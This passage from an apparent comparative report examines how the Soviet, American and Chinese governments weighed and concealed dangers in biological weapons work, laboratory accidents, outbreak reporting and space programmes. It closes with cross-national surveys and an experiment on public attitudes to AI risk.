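Secrecy probably added to the toll. The army did not reveal the nature of the outbreak even to local health authorities, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Doctors identified anthrax only on 11 April, and by the end of that day at least 21 people had died. Officials then blamed contaminated meat, burned meat at checkpoints and had stray dogs shot, while those who knew this explanation was false kept quiet.

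The official denial lasted 13 years and persuaded some able people. Soviet doctors presented the tainted-meat explanation in the United States in 1988, and Meselson, a Harvard biologist, called it plausible. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the truth as Russia's president in 1992. Six years later, a Russian general still claimed that nobody at the military site had fallen ill, although the compensation list includes five people who lived there.

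After the accident, the government moved anthrax production to an isolated town in Kazakhstan. As in the 1930s, leaders dealt with the danger partly by moving it further from people who mattered to them.

### American tests and the Dugway sheep

Fort Detrick, in Maryland, was the centre of the American programme. A 1997 history by the army physician George Christopher and colleagues counts 456 infections among its staff between 1943 and 1969, three of them fatal. No comparable Soviet count exists, but Tucker and Zilinskas report a few cases, including a scientist at a Siberian laboratory who died in 1988 after pricking himself with a needle. The American work was dangerous even though managers kept careful records, but without a Soviet count we can't tell which side was more careful.

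Fort Detrick's staff knew what kind of place they worked in, but people in American cities did not know that the military was simulating biological attacks on them. In 1950 the US Navy sprayed bacteria over San Francisco from a ship to learn how an attack would spread, and in 1966 the army released bacteria in the New York subway. The army told the Senate in 1977 that it had carried out 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969. Officials believed the bacteria were harmless, so they did not knowingly accept much risk, but they asked nobody's permission. *Insects as disease vectors* reports that a few people died after the San Francisco test, but it is uncertain whether the test caused the deaths. One dead man's family sued, and the courts ruled against them.

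In March 1968 a jet sprayed nerve agent at Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah. About 6,400 sheep died in the valleys to the east. Years earlier, local ranchers had opposed reopening the site, according to Utah History to Go's *Chemical Weapons Testing Created Controversy at Dugway*, but state and local officials had supported it. Army staff told reporters they had run no recent hazardous tests. The ranchers later said this denial had deprived them of the chance to treat their animals, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024).

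The army's denial lasted a week. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) credits Senator Frank Moss of Utah with ending it by releasing a Pentagon document that confirmed the test. The government paid the ranchers, but the army never fully admitted fault. Woolf's Salt Lake Tribune article *Army* (1998) revealed a 1970 military report that called the evidence of nerve agent "incontrovertible". The commander of Dugway still refused to accept responsibility.

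| | Aralsk, 1971 | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | American city tests, 1949–69 | Dugway, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials knew beforehand | Ships near the island would be in danger | The plant handled a deadly agent inside a large city | They thought the bacteria harmless | The agent was deadly, and winds could shift |
| Who bore the risk | A ship's crew and the people of a remote port | Workers and residents downwind | City residents, who had not consented | Ranchers and shepherds |
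| Position in the race | The Soviet Union believed the United States was ahead | The United States had already left the race | The United States knew little about its rival | The United States knew little about its rival |
| Disclosure | About 30 years later | After 13 years of denial | Mostly in 1977 | The test after a week, the strongest evidence after 30 years |
| What changed | No known change | Production moved to Kazakhstan | Testing ended with the programme | Congress restricted open-air tests |

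The United States was no more candid than the Soviet Union about tests that caused no visible harm, but it admitted the Dugway test much faster because dead sheep attracted reporters and a senator could embarrass the Pentagon.

### Why Nixon stopped and Brezhnev expanded

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The US programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

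Public accountability helps to explain why Nixon's administration reviewed its chemical and biological weapons, but not why it gave up the biological ones. The Dugway accident became international news, Congress questioned officials about both kinds of weapon, and protest against the Vietnam War made them unpopular. But the sheep had died from a chemical weapon, and Nixon kept the chemical arsenal, promising only not to use it first.

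The weapons' limited military usefulness explains that choice better. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. The speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying that "if somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Biological weapons were also cheap, and Meselson argued to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that by perfecting them the United States would show poorer countries how to build a weapon of mass destruction. Fear of another accident seems to have played a small part.

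Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons, and for a while they too seemed to be moving towards ending their biological weapons programme. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, claimed that military commanders considered ending it in the late 1960s because it was achieving so little. Then Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, argued for continuing it. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades, and Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up. He reportedly said that the party would never pay for new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

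Both countries had an eminent biologist with access to the leadership. Meselson made his case while legislators, journalists and rival government departments were also questioning the programme. Ovchinnikov made his in secret to a small group, and nobody outside it could object. The contrast is better evidence of how regimes make decisions than of how much danger their leaders will tolerate.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, on 10 April 1972. At about the same time, the Politburo ordered a large expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. By the late 1980s, according to Tucker and Zilinskas, about 60,000 people worked in it, many of them in a civilian pharmaceutical organisation that served as cover. Mikhail Gorbachev scaled the programme back after 1988, and Boris Yeltsin ordered its closure in 1992.

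The KGB told Soviet biological weapons scientists that the Americans were still secretly making such weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former American laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. The United States may have encouraged the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information that the American programme was continuing.

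The United States halted its biological weapons programme publicly, but Soviet officials lacked the trust that a mutual halt requires in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Nixon didn't need that trust, because he thought the United States could do without the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

The expansion deliberately breached the treaty. It also put far more people in contact with dangerous pathogens, under rules that prevented them from discussing accidents openly.

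### Five laboratory accidents

Most work on dangerous pathogens is unrelated to weapons. The table compares five accidents at laboratories and a vaccine factory. None involved a race between states, so the table shows any other pressure that was present.

| | What people in charge knew | Who bore the risk | Pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, Britain, 1978 (smallpox) | WHO inspectors had criticised the laboratory in May | A photographer who worked upstairs, and died | The laboratory was due to stop smallpox work that year | A public inquiry, and laboratories worldwide gave up their stocks |
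| Beijing, China, 2004 (SARS) | Staff handled virus that they had not fully killed | Researchers, their contacts and hospital staff | Urgent research after the 2003 epidemic | Senior officials lost their posts, and new national rules followed |
| Pirbright, Britain, 2007 (foot-and-mouth disease) | Managers knew that the drains needed repair | Livestock farmers nearby | An argument over who should pay for the repairs | Two official reports within about five weeks |
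| Dugway, United States, 2015 (anthrax) | Managers had played down earlier mishaps | Staff at nearly 200 laboratories that received samples | Routine supply work | An army inquiry that blamed named officers |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 (brucellosis) | The factory used expired disinfectant | More than 10,000 people who later tested positive | Vaccine production | The factory lost its licence, and eight people were punished |

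Pirbright is the clearest case of people in charge tolerating a known fault. A public and a private organisation shared the site and left an old pipe unrepaired while they discussed the cost. The Birmingham laboratory belonged to a university in a democracy, and its head was hurrying to finish his research before it had to stop.

Two researchers caught SARS at the national virology institute in Beijing, and it spread to their contacts. Nine people fell ill in all, and one researcher's mother died. The authorities responded much better than they had the year before, announcing the outbreak while it was still small and isolating hundreds of people.

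A factory in Lanzhou, China, released Brucella bacteria in July and August 2019, but local officials did not announce the outbreak until December, when about 180 people were known to be infected. The following September they reported 3,245 cases, and the count later passed 10,000. Brucellosis rarely spreads between people or kills them, so the delay caused less harm than it would have with smallpox.

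Autocracies can be open about laboratory accidents. When a student in Singapore caught SARS in a laboratory in 2003, the government invited foreign experts to investigate and published their criticisms within weeks. Democracies can fail to notice faults. Dugway had been sending out live anthrax, which its staff believed was dead, for about a decade before a private company in Maryland noticed. Nobody fell ill, but once the company told the authorities, the Pentagon had to trace every shipment in public.

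### What the lists of accidents can show

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents, some of them deliberate attacks. Most of the laboratory accidents it lists are from the United States, mainly because American researchers could find them. Campaigners used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain reports that laboratories had filed with the government, and several of the incidents came to light only that way. A review of medical journals had found just three of the 71.

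Manheim and Lewis call their total a lower bound for the United States and think it misses even more incidents in other countries. Their list also contains errors that affect counts by country, such as placing Singapore in the United States.

The largest entry, the 1977 influenza outbreak, shows the limits of counting accidents. A strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned and infected millions of people. Manheim and Lewis classify the outbreak as an accident. China and the Soviet Union reported the first cases, but nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, or which country it came from.

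*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found 309 infected people and eight deaths in 94 published reports. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, found 712 cases from 2000 to 2024. The increase comes partly from a longer period and a wider search, so it doesn't show that laboratories became more dangerous.

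Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Comparing regimes would also require knowing how many people in each country work with dangerous pathogens and for how many hours, which no published dataset records. Accident lists are useful for learning what goes wrong, such as needle injuries or samples that staff wrongly believed were dead, but not for ranking countries by safety.

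### Concealment of SARS and COVID-19

Concealment is easier to compare, because researchers can check what officials knew against what they announced. In April 2003, after China's government had hidden the SARS outbreak for months, the health minister declared the disease under control in Beijing. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to journalists that army hospitals had many more patients than the official count. The government dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor that month and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339. SARS killed about 770 people worldwide.

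China then built an electronic system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to national health officials, bypassing local government. In December 2019, when doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unknown pneumonia, local officials kept control of the reporting. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence by early January 2020, but it did not become public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without permission. The authorities closed that team's laboratory the next day. On 20 January, Chinese authorities confirmed that the disease spread between people.

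These episodes support Drexel and Kelley's account of officials who fear passing on bad news. They also show that the Chinese government had learned something, since it told the world about COVID-19 within weeks of the first known cases, not months. Elected leaders also misled the public. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he had played the virus down. Unlike Chinese officials, however, he could not stop his country's scientists from publishing what they knew.

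The origin of COVID-19 is disputed. Many virologists think the virus passed to people from animals at a market in Wuhan, where many early cases clustered. Others suspect a research-related accident in the city, where a laboratory studied related viruses. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group judged that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided information the group had requested.

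COVID-19 therefore can't count as a laboratory accident, or as evidence that Chinese laboratories are safe. Chinese officials' secrecy doesn't settle whether the virus came from a laboratory, because they also hid the first SARS epidemic, which came from animals.

### Current rules in the United States and China

American laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, accept inspections and report any loss or release. Separate rules cover experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, but they apply mainly to federally funded work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding such experiments in China and other countries with inadequate oversight. He also paused funding for the most dangerous experiments in the United States until the government had a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, but the government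 missed the deadline.

China issued its main laboratory rules in November 2004, months after the Beijing escapes. They sort laboratories into four safety levels, require approval for work on the most dangerous pathogens and require staff to report accidents. A biosecurity law that took effect in April 2021 added controls on risky biotechnology research regardless of who funds it, and in this respect Chinese law covers more than the American funding rules.

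The American and Chinese systems differ more in who can check whether laboratories comply. American reporters and campaigners have obtained accident reports and published them, sometimes after a long fight. Chinese reports go to officials, who decide what to release. In early 2020 China's central government also began requiring scientists to get approval before publishing research on the origin of COVID-19.

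A revised Chinese law on infectious diseases, in force since September 2025, forbids officials to interfere with outbreak reports and protects people whose honest warnings turn out to be wrong. These provisions resemble the reporting rules that Ding describes in Chinese aviation. The law's first real test will come when a doctor reports something a provincial government does not want reported.

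## Space programmes

Rocket launches are harder to hide than laboratory work, so historians know more about how the American, Soviet and Chinese space programmes weighed danger. Accidents in these programmes have hurt both astronauts, who understand much of the danger and often compete for a seat, and people living under the flight paths, who never agreed to the risk. A government that is careful with one group can still be careless with the other.

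| | R-16 missile, Soviet Union, 1960 | Apollo 1, United States, 1967 | Soyuz 1, Soviet Union, 1967 | Challenger, United States, 1986 | Long March 3B, China, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people in charge knew | The fuelled missile had leaked | A contractor had warned of fire | All three test flights had gone wrong | Engineers had advised against a launch in the cold | The rocket had never flown |
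| Who died | Soldiers, engineers and the commander | 3 astronauts | 1 cosmonaut | 7 crew, including a schoolteacher | 6 people by the official count |
| Pressure | Behind in long-range missiles | A Moon landing by 1970 | Behind in crewed flight | A crowded schedule, but no race | Competition for commercial launches |
| Disclosure | After 28 years | At once, with an inquiry in ten weeks | The death the same day, most of the faults much later | At once, with an inquiry in four months | The crash the same day, the toll after two weeks |
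| What changed | The missile flew again within about three months | A new cabin design, and 20 months without crewed flights | A new parachute container, and 18 months without crewed flights | New booster joints, and 32 months without flights | Stricter evacuation |

### Soviet deadlines

The R-16 was a weapon, but the Soviet missile and space programmes shared managers, engineers and a launch site. Soviet leaders needed the R-16 to back up Khrushchev's boasts about missile production. On 23 October 1960, the day planned for its first launch, the fuelled missile sprang a leak. The launch commission, under Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, ordered engineers to repair it without draining the tanks. The next day, half an hour before the new launch time, a control fault started the second-stage engine, and its flames burned into the full tanks below.

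About 200 people were near the pad. A colleague had asked Nedelin to move away, but he refused, asking whether he was not an officer like the rest. The Space Review gives estimates of 60 to 150 deaths, while a Soviet army newspaper gave 165, according to the Los Angeles Times' *165 Reported Killed in 1960 Blast* (1990). Nedelin's death counts against the argument that leaders will be careful when an accident could kill them too. He either thought an explosion unlikely or thought it worse to look afraid.

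Moscow announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. In 1965, a British newspaper reported the explosion based on a spy's account, according to a press clipping in CIA files. The official Soviet press first described it in April 1989, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*.

By early 1967 no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had completed ten crewed Gemini missions. Engineers had found 2,123 defects in the first flight model of the new Soyuz spacecraft, according to a history by Asif Siddiqi published by NASA. Then all three uncrewed test flights went wrong. One ship self-destructed during its return, one rocket exploded on the pad and killed an officer, and one capsule came down with a hole burnt in its base.

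Siddiqi's *Fifty years later*, in The Space Review, uses flight recordings to reconstruct the Soyuz 1 mission. Most senior engineers recommended putting a cosmonaut aboard. Three officials objected at different stages, and the majority overruled them. Nine days before the launch, specialists reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships that were due to meet in orbit. Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that he wasn't fully confident but saw no strong enough reason to object. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was pressing for a flight, and May Day and the 50th anniversary of the revolution were approaching. Yet in March Kamanin had told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo 1 astronauts, and that the Soviets were in no such hurry.

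Soyuz 1 lost much of its power when a solar panel failed to open, so controllers cancelled the launch of Soyuz 2 and its crew of three. Vladimir Komarov lined up the damaged craft by hand for its return, but the main parachute jammed and the reserve tangled, killing him. Soyuz 2 had the same parachute defect, which would probably have killed its crew.

Soviet managers had knowingly accepted a high risk, but they had not foreseen the failure that killed Komarov. Even the objectors never raised concerns about the parachute, although two of seven drop tests had failed the year before. Siddiqi blames a technological culture that "considered high risks acceptable" under constant political pressure, and a system that discouraged dissent.

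The race also contributed to the deaths of three cosmonauts on Soyuz 11 in June 1971. A valve opened too early as they returned from the first space station, and their cabin lost its air. They weren't wearing pressure suits, because a Soyuz with three people aboard had no room for them. Soviet crews had first flown without suits in 1964, when Soviet leaders wanted to put three people in orbit before the Americans could fly two. After the accident, Soyuz carried only two people, in suits, until 1980. The government reported the loss of pressure within two weeks. Soviet engineers later explained the fault to NASA, whose astronauts were preparing for the joint flight of 1975.

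The Soviet Union took a different kind of risk with its Moon rocket, the N1. Engineers never fired all 30 first-stage engines together on the ground. Amusing Planet's *N1* (2025) attributes this to schedule pressure and the lack of a test stand that could handle the thrust. Siddiqi's *Fighting Each Other* (2014) also describes managerial gridlock, shortages and a feud between two chief designers. All four N1 launches failed between 1969 and 1972, and one destroyed its pad. Nobody was aboard, so the Soviet Union lost money and time by skipping the ground tests, but no cosmonauts died.

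### Apollo and the odds NASA accepted

On 27 January 1967 three American astronauts were rehearsing a countdown in a cabin full of pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely. Their rocket held no fuel, so NASA hadn't classed the test as hazardous. A fire broke out, and they died before they could open the hatch. A manager at the contractor General Electric had warned NASA about fire four months earlier. Joseph Shea, who ran the Apollo spacecraft office, replied that there was enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but that if one did, it would be a serious problem.

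In Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!*, the NASA official Deke Slayton says the Apollo 1 fire "uncovered a whole barrel of snakes", and that without it the United States might never have reached the Moon. A Soviet trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, had died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, but Moscow kept his death secret until the 1980s. Knowing about it might have made NASA more careful, although American laboratories had already had oxygen fires.

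NASA then made the bold decision to send the second crewed Apollo mission, Apollo 8, into lunar orbit without a lander. When managers proposed this in August 1968, the lander was late, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. The mission's rocket, the Saturn V, had flown only twice, and on the second flight it had shaken violently and two engines had shut down early. The missing lander also added to the risk. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by using their lander as a lifeboat, but the same explosion would have killed the crew of Apollo 8.

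NASA's formal targets for Apollo were a 90 percent chance of completing a mission and a 99.9 percent chance of bringing the crew home. Private estimates were much lower. Susan Borman, the wife of Apollo 8's commander, recalled that Christopher Kraft, NASA's director of flight operations, had put her husband's chances at fifty-fifty. Neil Armstrong later said he had given his own crew a 90 percent chance of getting home from the first landing mission. According to a 1989 article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch in IEEE Spectrum, an early General Electric study had put the chance of landing people on the Moon and returning them safely below 5 percent. NASA's leadership stopped such calculations because it feared that publishing them would do harm, so an open programme in a democracy was concealing its odds from the taxpayers who funded it.

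The Soviet Union faced almost the same choice in 1968 and held back. Its uncrewed Zond 5 carried tortoises around the Moon in September, but Zond 6 lost cabin pressure in November and crashed, and officials wouldn't put a crew on the next flight. Apollo 8 flew in December. The Soviet decision shows that an autocracy that was behind and badly wanted to win could refuse a risky crewed flight, 19 months after Komarov's death. Soviet leaders didn't necessarily value cosmonauts more than NASA valued astronauts, because NASA had the better spacecraft and had just flown it successfully in Earth orbit with a crew.

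### Managers, engineers and the Space Shuttle

NASA put two astronauts aboard the Space Shuttle on its first flight, in 1981. The Soviet Union flew its own shuttle, Buran, only once, in 1988, with nobody aboard.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, had worried for years about the rockets' rubber seals. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, they advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA's booster managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

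The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to destroy the Shuttle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied a chance of about 1 in 4,000 of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights, and Challenger was lost on the 25th. NASA estimated in 2011 that the risk on each early flight had been roughly 1 in 10.

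Managers who believed the low figure did not think they were taking a large risk. As in the race models, a leader's belief about the danger can matter more than the leader's tolerance for it. The gap between the estimates also weakens the idea that everyone aboard had accepted the risk. Christa McAuliffe, the schoolteacher on Challenger, had volunteered, but for a flight that NASA was presenting as close to routine.

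In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the Shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused, partly because foam had struck earlier Shuttles without disaster. Seven astronauts died as Columbia returned to Earth. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote most of a chapter of the accident report. In *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* she attributes both the Challenger and Columbia disasters to schedule pressure and "structural secrecy", the loss of information between the layers of an organisation. Neither case involved a censor, and the race with the Soviet Union was over, but NASA managers were still defending a timetable.

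### Two fatal flights each

The Shuttle and Soyuz have flown more crews than any other spacecraft, and each has had two fatal flights.

| | Space Shuttle | Soyuz |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed flights | 135 | About 150 |
| Fatal flights | 2 | 2 |
| Deaths | 14 | 4 |
| Fatal flights per 100 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 95 percent range | 0.2 to 5.2 | 0.2 to 4.7 |

The last row gives the range of true accident rates that fits each programme's record reasonably well. If the Shuttle's true rate had been above 5.2 per 100 flights, for example, the chance of two or fewer fatal flights in 135 would have been below 2.5 percent. The ranges for the Shuttle and Soyuz overlap almost completely. By the same method, the Shuttle could have been anywhere from a twelfth as dangerous as Soyuz to 15 times as dangerous.

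More flights would narrow the ranges, but not soon. If one country's true rate were 1 per 100 and another's 2 per 100, each would have to fly about 2,300 crews before a comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. All countries together have flown only about 400.

Both fatal Soyuz accidents happened during the spacecraft's first ten crewed flights. No one has died on the roughly 140 crewed flights since then, under the Soviet Union and then Russia. This record is much better than the Shuttle's, but the difference could be luck, since a spacecraft as dangerous as the Shuttle would have had about a 12 percent chance of 140 safe flights in a row.

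Design choices are more informative than these counts. Soyuz crews survived launch failures in 1975, 1983 and 2018 because their capsules could get away from the rocket. For most of the Shuttle's history, its crews had no means of escape during the first two minutes of flight, because its designers had relied on the boosters not failing. In this respect, the American programme accepted a danger to its crews that the Soviet programme had designed its spacecraft to protect against.

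### When bringing a crew home looked unsafe

Three Chinese astronauts were due to leave their space station in Shenzhou-20 on 5 November 2025, but the commander had noticed damage to a window during final checks. The China Manned Space Agency postponed the return that morning, citing a possible hit by space debris (Zhao, 2025, *Space debris delays return of Shenzhou XX astronauts*). Nine days later the agency disclosed tiny cracks in the window and judged the ship unfit to carry people (CGTN, 2025, *China's Shenzhou-20 spacecraft found unfit for crewed return*). The crew came home that day in Shenzhou-21, which had just brought up their replacements.

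This solution moved some of the danger to the replacement crew, who had only the damaged ship to escape in. China launched an uncrewed Shenzhou-22 for them 11 days later, on 25 November, Scientific American reported. Shenzhou-20 landed with nobody aboard after 270 days in orbit, according to the journalist Leonard David.

Russia had done much the same in 2023, when it sent an empty Soyuz to replace one that had leaked coolant. So had NASA in 2024, when it brought Boeing's faulty Starliner capsule back empty. Three countries with quite different political systems made the same cautious choice. In each case another spacecraft was available and waiting had few drawbacks.

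A delay would have been a much bigger problem for Artemis II, NASA's first mission to carry people around the Moon since 1972, at a time when the United States wants to land there again before China does. In 2022 NASA's Orion capsule returned from an uncrewed test with damage at more than 100 places on its heat shield, where charred material had broken off instead of wearing away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. The next capsule already had a nearly identical shield. Replacing it would have delayed the flight by about a year, according to NASASpaceflight's *Artemis II rescheduled for spring of 2026* (2024), or two years, according to R&D World. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce its time at high temperatures.

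Some specialists disagreed in public. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, and Dan Rasky, a retired NASA heat-shield engineer, objected in The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, told CNN that NASA understood the problem and could manage it, though he also called the heat shield "deviant", TechSpot reported. NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, met heat-shield experts for more than three hours before the flight, but began by telling them he accepted the plan, according to a press account in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*.

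The crew flew in 2026 and returned safely. One success doesn't prove that the risk was small, since the Shuttle had survived many foam strikes before Columbia. But NASA had studied the damage for two years and told the astronauts about it, whereas its managers hadn't told Challenger's crew about the risk they faced. NASA was less open with the public. According to The Space Review, it avoided releasing pictures of the shield until its inspector general published them. It also blacked out much of an outside review before publishing it.

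### People under the flight path

On 15 February 1996 China's new Long March 3B rocket took off from Xichang, in the south-west, carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708. The rocket veered after two seconds and hit a hillside near the main gate 20 seconds later. Chinese officials cut the video feed as it fell, according to The Seattle Times' *China Rocket Crashes To Earth* (1996).

The official toll of the CZ-3B disaster was six dead and 57 injured, with more than 80 houses damaged. Western reports suggested up to 500 deaths after Israeli television broadcast footage of flattened homes, and an American engineer recalled a crowd outside the gate the evening before, according to The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)*. Chen argues in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)* that hundreds of deaths are very unlikely. The only large village nearby probably had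 500 to 1,000 residents, so 500 deaths would have killed at least half of them, but the village kept growing. Villagers also described evacuations before launches from as early as 1984, though some people refused to go. Chen thinks the true figure could be somewhat above six. Official secrecy left room for rumours that probably made the accident look worse than it was.

Chen also describes a rule that put the safety of the launch site ahead of that of people living nearby. For the first 15 seconds after a launch from Xichang, the rocket's self-destruct system was disabled to protect the site. In the 1996 crash, this left controllers about seven seconds to destroy the rocket before it hit the ground. They already knew that a failed launch could kill people on the ground, because falling debris from another Long March had killed six in January 1995, according to FlightGlobal. After the 1996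 crash, officials moved one village further away and, from 1998, cleared everyone from within 2.5 kilometres of the pad.

Foreign insurers and customers had more influence over the rocket than the villagers did. Insurers required an independent review by American, German and British experts before covering another launch. An American congressional report then accused China of gaining sensitive technology from the investigation, and the United States tightened its export controls. Fear of helping a rival improve its missiles limited cooperation on safety, as it had with coded locks for nuclear weapons.

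Even successful Chinese launches endanger people on the ground. China put its first three launch sites deep inland during the Cold War to protect them from attack (SpaceNews, 2024), so spent rocket stages fall on land. Officials moved more than 180,000 people for one launch in 2013, but debris still damaged two farmhouses (ABC News, *China's Space Launches Send People Below Running for Cover*, 2013). For another launch, they ordered more than 100,000 villagers in Guizhou province to go outside and watch the sky, and made some of them collect the debris (South China Morning Post). In June 2024, a booster that probably contained highly toxic propellant fell near a village in Guizhou. A notice had told residents to leave their homes before the launch and forbidden them to photograph the debris or share videos of it (KTVZ, *Suspected Chinese rocket debris seen falling over village after launch,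 video shows*).

China's warnings and evacuations have probably saved lives, and there are no confirmed deaths from falling rocket stages in recent years. But China has repeatedly put the same communities at risk for decades, much as nuclear powers did with people near their test sites.

American rockets normally drop their stages in the sea. In 1947 a test missile from New Mexico went off course and crashed near Ciudad Juárez, and Mexico then refused to let missiles from a proposed site in California fly over its territory. The United States chose Florida instead. American rules now allow a commercial launch only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than one per 10,000 launches. NASA asked the companies that carry its astronauts to keep the chance of losing a crew below 1 in 270 per mission. The government allows much less danger to bystanders than to volunteers, although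 the two figures measure slightly different things.

The regimes differ most in their treatment of bystanders, and only part of that difference comes from politics. China built its inland launch sites when it was poor and feared attack. It opened a coastal site on Hainan in 2016 but has kept using the inland ones. An American government that regularly dropped toxic boosters near villages would face lawsuits, hostile news coverage and angry members of Congress. Chinese villagers have few ways to object, and officials can even forbid them to film the boosters that land beside their homes.

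## Surveys, experiments and simulation games

The historical cases show what officials decided. Surveys can also measure how ordinary people weigh AI's dangers against its benefits, and Drexel and Kelley based part of their argument on Chinese answers to a survey question about this. Chinese optimism matters to that argument only if it reflects the political system and if public opinion affects policy.

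### What people say about AI

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked respondents how AI's benefits compared with its risks for them personally, and whether existing laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Their survey, for the Pew Research Center, did not include China.

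| | Regime type | Benefits outweigh risks (%) | Safeguards are enough (%) | More concerned than excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 69 | 69 | Not surveyed |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 55 | 68 | Not surveyed |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 55 | 73 | 19 |
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | 51 | 50 | 26 |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | 44 | 54 | 48 |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | 37 | 33 | 39 |
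| United States | Electoral democracy | 35 | 29 | 50 |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 49 | 37 | 16 |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | 41 | 23 | 28 |
| Germany | Liberal democracy | 37 | 33 | 29 |

People in the autocracies are more optimistic on average, but the democracies vary widely. South Koreans were the least concerned of all 25 publics in the Pew survey, and Americans were among the most concerned. Germans and Japanese were about as concerned as Turks. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, based on a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Canadians, Australians and Britons share the Americans' nervousness. American pessimism therefore seems more related to something English-speaking countries share than to democracy. In June 2026 Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021.

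Countries differ less in how they see AI's risks than in how they see its benefits. Gillespie and colleagues found that 79 percent of people in advanced economies and 78 percent in emerging ones were moderately or highly concerned about the risks. China had the lowest share, at 67 percent, but Chinese and Japanese respondents gave the risks the same average rating, 3.1 out of 5.

Chinese respondents also seem to know that AI goes wrong. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports in its summary of the Chinese results that 51 percent said they had experienced or seen harm from AI, compared with 40 percent in advanced economies. This is some evidence against the idea that censorship has left them unaware of AI's failures. But most of what they reported was probably everyday failures, such as wrong answers from a chatbot, and censorship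 could still hide a serious accident.

None of these questions measures how much risk of a catastrophic accident people would accept. Gillespie and colleagues asked each respondent about one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring, or AI in general. Respondents worried most about cybersecurity and the loss of human contact, and in China and a few other countries also about job losses. Someone can expect AI to improve their doctor's diagnoses and still oppose building a system that its operators might not be able to control.

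### Choosing between safety and innovation

An experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to the safety–speed trade-off. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, and each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs. Because the other features balanced out, the difference in how often people chose safety and innovation proposals shows how much the goal mattered.

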